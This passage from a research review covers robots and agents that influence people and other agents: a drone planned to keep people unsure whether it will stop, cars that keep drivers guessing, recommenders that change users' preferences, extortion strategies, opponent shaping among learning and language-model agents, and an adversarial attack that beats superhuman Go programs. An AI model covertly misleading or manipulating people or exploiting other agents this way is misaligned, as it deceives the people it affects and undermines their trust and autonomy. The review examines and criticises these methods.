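| 90% | rises to 96% (entropy 0.22 bits) | falls to 56% (0.99 bits) |
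| 56% | rises to 79% (0.73 bits) | falls to 16% (0.62 bits) |

At first the bonus favors flying on, which leaves the person with close to even odds on whether the drone is careless. In the next encounter the bonus favors backing off, because a second bold crossing would convince the person that the drone is careless. So the drone mixes boldness and caution, and the person can't rely on either.

In simulation, this planner slowed five kinds of artificial driver more than the original or noisy planner did. One kind imitated the study's participants in their first four highway encounters, and another imitated them in their last four.

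Eleven people then walked back and forth across a room, collecting blocks for a tower, while a drone flew across their path. Each person had 25 encounters with the original planner and 25 with the new one. The original planner always made the drone back off when the person came within a fixed distance. The new one switched at random between a shorter and a longer distance, and the drone spent significantly less time backing off (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001).

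The statistical test treats hundreds of measurements from 11 people as independent, which overstates the certainty. The measure is also a problem, because a drone that lets people come closer before it reverses will spend less time reversing even if they walk exactly as before. The study also did not clearly repeat the finding that influence fades. The original drone backed off more in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

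### Doubt about whether the robot will stop

By Carroll and colleagues' criteria, the drone has both an incentive and the intent to influence people. Its reward increases directly with their uncertainty, and the planner would act differently if people formed their beliefs differently.

It is less clear whether the drone's influence is covert. Anyone can see that the drone is erratic, but they may blame bad engineering. They also don't know that it is built to avoid them and will back off once they are close enough. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that such robots may "mislead" people. If people were told about the design, they still couldn't tell how close the drone would come this time, but they would know that it would back off.

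The harm in the laboratory was probably a delay of a few seconds and perhaps a fright. On a road it could be greater, since a driver who wrongly thinks a car won't stop may swerve or brake hard in front of somebody else. This method is more like the false merge signal described in the first section than an open nudge.

It also resembles a bluff in the game of chicken, because the drone creates the doubt that makes Millard-Ball's pedestrian wait, but doesn't hit anyone. That is much better than a car that sometimes really won't stop. But the safety of anyone who calls the bluff depends on the robot's sensors and brakes working at short range.

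The researchers justify this mainly by arguing that a robot can no longer do its job once its influence fades. In one of their examples, that job is keeping other drivers below the speed limit. This is a reasonable defense of slowing a dangerous driver, but not of merely getting a drone across a room faster. They also argue that human drivers are never perfectly predictable. That supports varying the robot's path, but most human drivers don't try to make others doubt that they would avoid a crash.

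### Planning for people who adapt

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, add that influence is unavoidable. A car that always yields teaches people to drive aggressively, and one that keeps cutting in may do the same. The researchers therefore want robots to account for these long-term effects. They call a robot's policy influential if it changes how the human behaves and gives the robot more reward than its initial policy would, whether the human gains or loses.

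Their framework describes the human with two hidden quantities:

$$u_H^t = \pi_H(x^t, z^t)$$
$$z^{t+1} = g_s(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t, z^t, \phi^t)$$
$$\phi^{t+1} = g_l(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t, \phi^t)$$

The strategy $z$, such as driving defensively, determines what the human does in situation $x$. The response rules $\phi$, such as "slow down if the car cuts in", determine how the strategy changes. The functions $g_s$ and $g_l$ describe the short-term and long-term changes, respectively. A driver tired of slowing down may adopt a new rule, "speed up if the car cuts in", and the same maneuver then has the opposite effect.

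One of the simulated drivers in the paper turns aggressive once the car has merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters. Suppose, with invented rewards, that merging earns the car 1 if the driver is defensive and −1 if the driver is aggressive, and that staying in its lane earns 0. A planner that ignores $\phi$ merges every time. Over 30 encounters, it earns 4 from the first four and loses 26 in the rest, for a total of −22. A planner that accounts for the rule merges every other time, which keeps the driver defensive and earns 15. In this case, planning further ahead makes the car more considerate, although its reward includes nothing for the driver.

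A real driver's $z$ and $\phi$ are hidden, so the car has to plan while estimating them. The researchers treat this as a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the robot can see part of the situation and must infer the rest. The robot works as follows:

1. It keeps a belief over the possible values of $z$ and $\phi$ and updates it after each human action.
2. For each action it could take, it predicts how the physical situation, $z$ and $\phi$ would change.
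3. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over all the encounters still to come.

Solving the problem exactly is usually infeasible, so the researchers used an algorithm that samples possible futures. Each additional person adds another $z$ and $\phi$, and the tests so far have involved only one person at a time.

Earlier methods are simplified versions of the framework. The leader-follower planner treats $z$ as the robot's planned actions, assumes that the human can see them, and drops $\phi$. Nothing is then hidden, and the human makes the best response. Other methods learn a hidden strategy from repeated encounters. They keep $z$ but hold $\phi$ constant, and they assume that the hidden quantities will become known at the next step, so the robot never acts just to learn about them. Dropping $\phi$ or holding it constant removes the long-term change in the human, which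 would explain why the influence of these methods fades.

The framework also covers the drone, whose planner looks only one step ahead and treats $\phi$ as the person's estimate of the robot's reward. The 2025 paper reports the same 11-person study but renames that planner. The entropy bonus relies on the further assumption that unsure people yield, which the general framework doesn't need.

In a new study, 20 people each drove 180 simulator trials with the original planner, a noisy version of it and the fuller planner, with 30 trials per planner on a highway and 30 at an intersection. The fuller planner held drivers back significantly more than either alternative in both settings (p < 0.001). It also had fewer collisions at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy version on the highway.

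Participants rated the new planner as harder to predict than the other two and felt they had to change their driving more. The planner's reward contained no bonus for confusing people, and its unpredictability apparently emerged because it helped to slow drivers down. Checking a reward function for an explicit confusion term would therefore not be enough to detect this behavior. The noisy car was easier to predict than the new one, which suggests that random wobbles do little to hide what a car is about to do.

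### What unpredictability costs

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, asked people whether they trusted the car, which the 2025 study had not done. In a simulator, 30 people each had 20 encounters with each of three versions of a car that tried to merge in front of them. A transparent version signaled clearly that it would accommodate the driver, and an unpredictable one tried to keep the driver guessing. An adaptive version started out transparent but became unpredictable when fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded, or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield. Participants rated each version from 1 to 7.

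| Median rating | Transparent | Adaptive | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |

People increasingly exploited the transparent car. The adaptive car limited this exploitation about as well as the unpredictable one (p = 0.811) and earned significantly more trust. But its trust rating of 3 out of 7 was still below the middle of the scale, and it made people just as tense. In a test on a small electric vehicle, the adaptive approach kept getting a human driver to yield over ten encounters.

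Mun and colleagues tested a car that was both predictable and assertive only in simulation, not in the study with people. Simulated drivers got about as far against it (1,963 units of distance) as against the transparent car (1,958), and farther than against the unpredictable car (1,534). They conclude that predictability matters more than whether the car seems assertive. However, they had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when unsure and aggressive when sure, so the result largely follows from that programming.

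Real drivers may behave differently. The drivers in Broaddus and colleagues' experiment nearly always let the car that never yielded go first, and that car was entirely predictable. If an assertive car can be easy to read, as Waymo argues, making it unpredictable may needlessly lose people's trust.

### Robots that teach and robots that steer

Influence can also leave people better informed. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, studied people learning to control a robot arm with hand gestures. The arm drifted to one side, and they had to learn to correct for it. The robot could blend its own commands with theirs, half and half, and its reward was

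$$r_R = -\lVert\theta_H - \theta^*\rVert^2 - \lVert u - u_H\rVert^2$$

where $\theta_H$ is the person's current idea of how the arm moves, $\theta^*$ is how it really moves, $u_H$ is the person's command and $u$ is the command the arm carries out. The robot earns more as the person's idea becomes accurate and loses reward for interfering. To predict how people learn, the researchers trained a neural network on recordings of 12 others who had practiced without help.

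The robot solved this by exaggerating the drift at first. Suppose the true drift is 10, the operator expects none, and each attempt closes 30% of the gap between the drift they expect and the drift they see. After two normal attempts, they expect a drift of 5.1. If the robot shows them a drift of 20 instead, they expect 10.2 after two attempts, which is close to the true drift, so the robot can stop exaggerating.

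In one study, ten operators gave significantly better commands when the robot taught them than when they practiced alone (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). They didn't notice any improvement (p = 0.689), perhaps because each attempt lasted only about a minute. The sessions were also too short to show whether the benefit lasted.

The robot arm in *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) steered people without teaching them anything. It pushed four colored blocks across a table, some closer to the person than others, and the person stacked them. The robot earned more reward when the tower matched a target that only the robot knew. It used previous rounds to estimate how the person was choosing the order of the blocks, then picked the push with the highest predicted reward from those it had already learned. For example, if the person builds from the top down, the robot should leave the block it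 wants on top closest to them.

Eighteen people each built 35 towers, half of them with this robot and half with one using an older method. By the last five rounds, the new robot was getting significantly closer to its target (F(1,88) = 72.06, p < 0.001), even with people who built in a way not included in its training. But the researchers had told participants which building method to use, so the robot mostly had to infer a rule people were already following. Participants also had no reason to prefer a different tower.

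Both arms have an incentive to influence people and act on it, and both are at least as covert as the drone. The operators received no explanation of the exaggerated drift, and the builders never learned what the target was. So covertness can't distinguish the arms from a robot that misleads people, and even the teaching arm briefly creates a false impression.

The difference is partly in what people end up believing. The teaching arm loses reward as long as the operator is mistaken, while the drone gains reward by keeping the person unsure of something its designers know. The tower arm doesn't try to change what people believe about it, so whether its influence is harmful depends on whose goal the tower serves. In a factory where the robot and the worker have the same goal, steering the worker is harmless, though it would be simpler to tell them what to build. If the worker wanted a different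 tower, the same algorithm would work against them, because its reward counts only the robot's target.

A similar problem arises when robots try to find out what people want. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that steer people into situations where the people's actions reveal their goals. The robot can then use that knowledge to help a collaborator or beat a competitor.

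### Systems that change what people want

Tian and colleagues also ran simulations in which the robot changed a person's goal. The person wants to put an object in one of three trays but hasn't noticed that only one has room. The robot pulls early and hard toward the tray with room, until the person starts wanting that tray too. Tian and colleagues assume that the robot "knows best". This seems harmless when the other trays are full, although pointing at the full trays would respect the person's judgment more. It becomes a problem when the robot is wrong, or when people could reasonably disagree about the goal.

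Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine that problem for assistants and recommendation systems. They let a person's reward function $R_\theta$ depend on a mental state $\theta$, which includes beliefs, preferences and moods and which the system can change. A system that adds up people's satisfaction as they feel it at each moment then maximizes

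$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ the system's action.

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, three steps of conspiracy theories add up to 100, so the system converts him. Bob ends up satisfied, though he would have objected beforehand.

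Judging everything by a person's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem. Derek, another invented character, wants to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that followed initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there while he was miserable. It would also leave a convinced conspiracy theorist as he was.

Changing how far ahead the system plans is not enough either. A system that looks only one step ahead can't carry out a long campaign of persuasion, but it may show people clickbait because it doesn't predict that they will stop trusting its recommendations. Planning further ahead lets it account for that loss of trust, but also makes slower kinds of influence worthwhile. The framework of Sagheb and colleagues has both effects. A robot using it can hold back from a merge to avoid provoking a driver, or keep a driver subdued for longer.

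Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what such a system should aim for and find problems with all of them. The most cautious allows a policy $\pi$ only if it does at least as well as inaction by the standards of every mental state the person could be in:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged from state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Converting Bob fails this test because the original Bob would object. The drone probably fails too, because neither a confused nor a confident person gains anything from waiting for it.

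But the test could also rule out helpful influence. A person who wrongly thinks the first tray has room may judge the robot's pull toward another tray a mistake, and that judgment counts as much as an informed one. Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction may be the only policy that passes. The test also covers only the person being influenced, so a car that slowed a reckless driver could fail even if doing so saved a cyclist.

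### A car that helps produce the behavior it measures

All these methods need to estimate what someone is thinking, and influencing that person makes this harder. Feng (2026) considers cars that talk with their drivers, remember earlier trips and adjust what they do next, in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*. One such car approaches unfamiliar roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says, "I'm ready." They may have understood the road layout, or they may only be doing as the car asked.

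If a driver looks at the blocked lane without being prompted, that is some evidence that they have noticed the problem. The same glance is much weaker evidence after the car has told them to look, so the car's estimate of what the driver has noticed can be wrong even if its eye-tracking camera is perfectly accurate. The car could ask which lane is open, but answering takes attention and time that the driver may need to take over.

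Feng offers an argument and a research agenda but reports no experiment. She recommends that researchers use a simulator to randomly vary what the car says, including whether it speaks at all, and measure whether drivers then understand the road and take control safely. Without random assignment, prompts could look useful only because the car gave them in easy situations or to responsive drivers. Repeated use adds another problem, because the car's record of a driver's habits can go out of date while the driver is also learning what to expect from the car. A software update can then change the car's abilities and make both the record and the driver's expectations wrong.

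## Exploiting an opponent in repeated games

In a game with fixed rules and few moves, researchers can calculate both what a player gains from an opponent's habit and what the player could lose if the opponent changes it, whereas nobody can calculate exactly how much a car risks by relying on a prediction about a driver.

### The cost of betting on a habit

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. An opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points a round. But an opponent who notices this will switch to scissors, and the paper player will then lose 1 point every round.

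The safe strategy is to choose each option at random with probability 1/3. It averages 0 against any opponent, so its exploitability is zero, but it gains nothing from the opponent's tendency to play rock. If both players use it, neither can do better by changing alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

A player can also mix the two, playing paper with probability $w$ and the safe strategy otherwise. On average, this gains $w/4$ a round and risks losing $w$, so the risk is four times the gain however small $w$ is. With $w = 0.2$, for example, the player gains 0.05 and could lose 0.2.

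Playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds is a better compromise. On average, it gains about 0.17 a round against the opponent who favors rock and loses at most 0.33 a round against any opponent, so its worst loss is only twice its gain. Rock helps because it beats scissors, the move an opponent would use to punish too much paper.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a general way to compute such compromises, which they called restricted Nash responses. The exploiter assumes that the opponent follows the predicted strategy with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as well as possible. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a game that begins with a chance move, which determines whether the opponent has to follow the prediction or may play freely. Only the opponent sees the outcome of this move. The exploiter's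 equilibrium strategy in this modified game is the restricted Nash response.

| Value of $p$ | Restricted Nash response | Gain if the prediction is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each option a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

When $p$ is below 2/3, the opponent can offset the habit by playing less rock whenever it is free to choose, so that it plays rock, paper and scissors equally often overall. The exploiter then gains nothing by favoring paper. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the predicted opponent.

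They tested the method on two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They typically watched a poker program play 5 million hands, modeled it from how often it took each action, and computed a best response to the model. They also computed a restricted Nash response, choosing $p$ so that the response's exploitability was about 100. The unit is a thousandth of a small bet per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. The averages here cover the seven other programs in each row.

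| Target program | Best response against target | Best response against others | Restricted response against target | Restricted response against others | Near-equilibrium program against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −63 | 234 | 32 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 |

The best responses beat their targets by wide margins and lost heavily to almost everything else. Even a small error in the model reduced their winnings substantially. Two other programs differed only in how long the same algorithm had run, but the best response to the first won about 30% less against the second than the best response to the second did. For the restricted responses, the corresponding drop was about 5%.

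In every row of the table, the restricted response won less than the near-equilibrium program did against programs other than its target, so an exploiter needs some way to find out whom it is playing. Johanson and colleagues gave an algorithm four restricted responses and let it learn which worked best during matches of 1,000 hands. It won more than the near-equilibrium program did, even against two unfamiliar competition programs. When it chose among best responses instead, it did poorly against those two.

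### Risking only what the opponent gives away

A player who uses a restricted Nash response risks some loss. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent and still expect to earn at least as much as equilibrium play guarantees. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible.

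Their method depends on gifts, which are mistakes that cost the opponent something even against an equilibrium strategy. The player keeps a running balance $k$ of the gifts received so far. In a game where both sides move once and then see each other's move, the balance after round $t$ is

$$k^{t+1} = k^t + u(\sigma^t, a^t) - v$$

where $\sigma^t$ is the player's strategy, $a^t$ is the opponent's move, $u$ is the player's expected score and $v$ is what equilibrium play guarantees. In one version, the player uses the equilibrium strategy until the balance covers the exploitability of the best response, then switches to that best response. Because the formula uses the expected score, points won by luck don't count as gifts.

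In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the opponent can't give gifts. Rock, paper and scissors all average 0 against the safe strategy, so the opponent loses nothing by favoring rock, and a player who insists on complete safety can't exploit the habit. Now suppose an opponent who shows a hand too late forfeits the round and loses 1 point. One late hand raises $k$ from 0 to 1, which is enough to cover the risk of playing paper with certainty for one round. If the opponent plays scissors in that round, $k$ falls back to 0 and the player returns to the safe strategy. If the opponent plays rock, $k$ rises to 2 and the player can keep playing paper.

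The method needs an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for the largest games, such as two-player no-limit Texas hold'em with its roughly $10^{161}$ decision points. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure gifts against the worst result the player's starting strategy could produce. The player can then exploit an opponent without falling below that level, but a weak starting strategy gives only a weak guarantee.

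Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, let the player set a limit on exploitability and check each strategy against it before use. Their program works as follows:

1. It counts how often the opponent takes each action in each type of situation. It treats a frequency as a weakness only when the evidence puts it more than 10 percentage points away from equilibrium play. The chance of any false alarm during a match is at most 5%.
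2. It builds a model of the opponent that assumes the smallest deviation consistent with the evidence.
3. It computes restricted responses to this model for several values of $p$.
4. It calculates how much a perfect opponent could win from each candidate, and rejects any candidate that exceeds the limit.

The last step doesn't use the model, so a mistaken model can reduce the winnings but can't raise the exploitability above the limit. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, the program won 6.2 times as much from 24 scripted opponents as did a rule that exploited either fully or not at all, and its exploitability stayed within the limit of 0.15 chips a hand. A mixture of the equilibrium strategy and a best response, based on the same model, had an exploitability of 2.04. Like mixing paper into the safe strategy, it has no protection against the reply that beats the best response.

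The limit applies to each hand, so an opponent who kept finding the right reply could keep winning up to 0.15 chips a hand. Ganzfried and Sandholm's balance rules out such a steady loss. The program also needed longer matches to confirm weaknesses in a larger version of Leduc. The final check requires searching the entire game, which is feasible only for small games.

### How an attacker beat superhuman Go programs

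Go is much too large for that check. KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, had beaten strong opponents, but those wins revealed little about how it would do against one looking only for its mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for such mistakes. It searched ahead using a model of how KataGo would reply, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

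Although the attacker did not play Go well, it led KataGo into serious blunders that an ordinary strong opponent would have had little reason to look for. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, so these programs shared the weakness. Human experts also learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that training KataGo against the attack did not remove the core vulnerability. Such training teaches a program to answer the attacks it has seen, but exploitability depends on the best attack anyone could find. This is a concern for the driving software described earlier, whose designers also rely on training against known attacks, although a driver trying to mislead a car has far less control over the situation than a Go player has over the board.

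### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

In poker and Go, whatever one side wins the other loses. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect, and both can gain by cooperating, which gives an exploiter a different opportunity. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

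Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force an unequal division when the game repeats indefinitely. Their extortioner fixes an extortion factor, such as 3, and looks only at the last round. If $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the long-run average scores of the extortioner and the partner, then

$$s_X - 1 = 3\,(s_Y - 1)$$

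whatever the partner does. For every point the partner earns above the 1 point for mutual defection, the extortioner earns three.

| Last round | Points (extortioner, partner) | Extortioner's points minus 1, less three times partner's points minus 1 | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
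| Only the partner cooperated | 5, 0 | +7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson proved the result with determinants and named such strategies zero-determinant strategies, but the table shows why it holds. We can count the extortioner's last move as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and compare it with the chance of cooperating next. After mutual cooperation, the change is from 1 to 11/13, or −4/26. In the other rows, it is −13/26, +7/26 and 0. The change is always 1/26 of the number in the third column. Over many rounds, the changes must average zero, because the rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The third column therefore also averages zero, which is the equation above.

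| Partner's strategy | How often the extortioner cooperates | Extortioner's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 29% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The partner's best response is to cooperate every time, even though the extortioner defects in more than a third of the rounds. A partner that only makes small changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its own score will tend to move toward full cooperation. Press and Dyson simulated such partners with an extortion factor of 5 and found that the partner ended up cooperating fully in every run, averaging 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94, but they did not prove that this always happens. Remembering more of the past doesn't help the partner, because the extortioner's strategy uses only the last round. As the extortion factor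 increases, however, the partner's best score falls toward 1 and its incentive to cooperate disappears.

A partner that understands the extortioner's strategy can refuse to cooperate. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Refusing lowers the partner's score by 0.91 points a round and the extortioner's by 2.73, so the extortioner has a strong reason to offer better terms. But refusal helps only if the extortioner notices and can change strategy. If the extortioner has fixed the strategy and left, as in Press and Dyson's example, the partner has to accept 1.91 points a round or do worse. This commitment makes the threat effective, as it does for the leader in a leader-follower game.

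Extortion leaves the partner better off than constant defection would but worse off than mutual cooperation, so whether it harms the partner depends on the comparison, as it did with the courtesy term for merging cars. Extortion is also fairly covert, since a partner who sees only the moves may think the extortioner is cooperative but unreliable.

### What people and evolving populations do

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had people play against extortionate and generous computer programs. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* gives the details. First-year biology students in Germany played 60 rounds without knowing that their opponent was a program. The payoffs were a tenth of those above, in euros. The harsher extortionate program had an extortion factor of 3, and the milder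 one had a factor of 1.5.

Against the harsher program, a student who always cooperated would have earned about 19 cents a round in the long run, compared with 10 cents for one who always defected. The extortionate programs outscored each of their human opponents, but they earned less than the generous programs because people refused to cooperate fully with extortionate play, even though this reduced their own earnings.

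*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) found the opposite. An earlier version, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), notes that the students in Hilbe's experiment cooperated only half as often with the extortionate programs as with the generous ones, and suggests that they may have had too little opportunity to learn. If so, their refusal may partly have been slow learning. Together, the two experiments suggest that extortion can work on people given enough time, but they don't show that people stop caring about fairness.

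People also try extortion themselves. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that participants succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither the victim nor the extortioner could do better by changing strategy alone. In other games, attempts at extortion led both sides to stop cooperating.

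Evolution tends to work against extortioners because, as they become common, they meet each other more often. Two extortioners with a factor of 3 would each have to earn three times the other's surplus, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so they defect forever and get 1 point each. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) adds that extortioners could gain a temporary advantage by recognizing each other, until other strategies evolved to counter the recognition.

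Extortioners may still have a temporary role. In a population that always defects, an extortioner earns the same 1 point as everyone else and can spread by chance. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that this can help the population move away from constant defection, because extortioners cooperate with partners who cooperate.

A program can be designed to adapt without submitting to extortion. The program in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) looks for the best way to play against several types of opponent, but switches to a strategy that enforces a fair share if it finds evidence of exploitation. This is meant to leave opponents with no incentive to adopt an exploitative strategy. Unlike Press and Dyson's adapting partner, the program takes account of what its adaptability encourages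 others to do.

### Shaping how another agent learns

Press and Dyson's extortioner uses a strategy worked out in advance. A learning agent can also discover how to influence its partner by predicting how the partner will learn, which researchers call opponent shaping. Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed an early and influential method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017).

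Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the numbers that determine two agents' strategies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected rewards. An ordinary learner, which researchers call naive, changes its own numbers in whatever direction raises its reward and treats the other agent as fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that the other is a naive learner about to take the step

$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial \theta_2}$$

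and tries to maximize its reward after that step, $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$. With one number per agent, its update rule is approximately

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\left[\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_1} + \eta\,\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial\theta_1\,\partial\theta_2}\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial\theta_2}\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the LOLA agent's own learning steps and $\eta$ is how fast it assumes the other agent learns. The first term in the brackets is the direct gain. The second is the effect on the other agent's next learning step, multiplied by what that step is worth to the LOLA agent. Sadigh's merging planner used a similar sum, but with the driver's immediate reaction in place of a learning step.

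An invented example shows how the extra term changes behavior. An investor sends a fraction $q$ of a dollar to a trustee, the money doubles, and the trustee returns a share $r$ of it. The trustee earns $2(1-r)q$ and the investor earns $(2r-1)q$. Both $q$ and $r$ start at one half. For the trustee, the direct term is $-2q = -1$, so a naive trustee returns less. The shaping term is $\eta \times 2 \times 2(1-r) = 2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the investor's learning rate. With $\eta = 1$ the total is +1, and the trustee returns more to encourage the investor to send more. With $\eta = 0.1$ the total is −0.8, and the trustee returns less because the investor learns too slowly for the encouragement to recoup the money returned.

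If $\eta$ stays at 1 and both agents learn in small, equal steps, they end up as follows.

| Who uses LOLA | Fraction invested | Share returned | Trustee earns | Investor earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Only the trustee | 100% | 50% | $1 | $0 |
| Both | 20% | 90% | $0.04 | $0.16 |

When only the trustee uses LOLA, it raises the share it returns to about 68%, which draws the investor into sending more, then gradually lowers it. The investor ends up sending the whole dollar and just breaking even. Total earnings are as high as they can be, but the trustee gets all the profit.

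When both players use LOLA, each holds back to teach the other, and most of the possible gain is lost. Each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because they expect to shape others without having to adapt in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces failures of LOLA to the same habit of pushing ahead and expecting the other agent to respond.

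Mutual shaping worked better in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat, so they mostly cooperated. Shaping can therefore lead to exploitation, waste or cooperation, depending on the game and on whether the partner is also shaping.

### Agents that work out whom they are playing

LOLA needs the partner's parameters, or an estimate of them, and a correct guess about how the partner learns. Both are hard to obtain for a large language model. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) introduced ShapeLLM, which needs no model of the partner's learning rule and presents the game to the agents in structured text prompts. One agent acts as the shaper while its partner keeps learning. These experiments were the first of their kind with language models, and they showed that such agents can influence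 each other's learning through interaction alone.

Language models also adapt through in-context learning, which uses what has already happened in a conversation and leaves their parameters unchanged. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied how this affects cooperation. They had small sequence models play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Like language models, these models predict what comes next in a series.

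Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent. The rest were against simple programs that chose each move at random, with fixed probabilities that depended only on what happened in the last round. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced and had to work it out from its moves. The learning agents ended up cooperating with each other with each of two learning algorithms.

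Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the simple programs. It learned to identify its opponent within a game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze that agent's parameters and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because the frozen agent still adapted within each game and gave in.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Within each game, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and training then reinforced the cooperation.

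In this experiment, two agents that were each vulnerable to extortion came to cooperate by trying to extort each other. They could respond to pressure as well as apply it, whereas two of Press and Dyson's extortioners would have defected forever, because their strategies are fixed and neither gives in.

Agents that didn't have to work out whom they were facing learned to defect. This happened when the researchers told them the opponent's identity at the start, and also when they trained only against another learning agent and never against the simple programs. In both cases, the agents had no reason to learn to adapt within a game, so a partner couldn't get them to cooperate more by rewarding cooperation.

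Weis and colleagues suggest that this could be a practical way to get larger models to cooperate, since they already learn in context and train on varied material. They tested it only on small networks in one two-player game with two possible moves. Cooperation also depended on both sides continuing to learn. A language model with fixed parameters that still adapts during a conversation is much like the frozen agent, and a rival trained specifically against it might learn to extort it instead of cooperating.

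## Language-model agents that sell, bargain and persuade

The agents in the previous section learned about each other from moves alone. Agents that use language can also ask what someone wants, make promises and argue. This gives them more evidence about others' intentions, but that evidence is easier to fake, and anyone who can talk to such an agent can try to persuade it.

### Cicero and its promises

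Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Before each turn they negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once, and nothing binds them to what they promised. In November 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a program that played the game with people by text message. Today's language models are far more capable, but Cicero's designers kept predicting intentions separate from writing messages, which makes it easy to see how the two fit together:

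1. A model trained on more than 40,000 online games predicted each player's next moves from the board and the messages so far.
2. A planning algorithm adjusted these predictions for what each player stood to gain, while keeping them close to how people play. It then chose Cicero's own moves and the moves it wanted from the player it was writing to.
3. A language model wrote a message that fitted both sets of moves.
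4. Filters rejected messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would probably weaken Cicero's position, for example by warning somebody of an attack.

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

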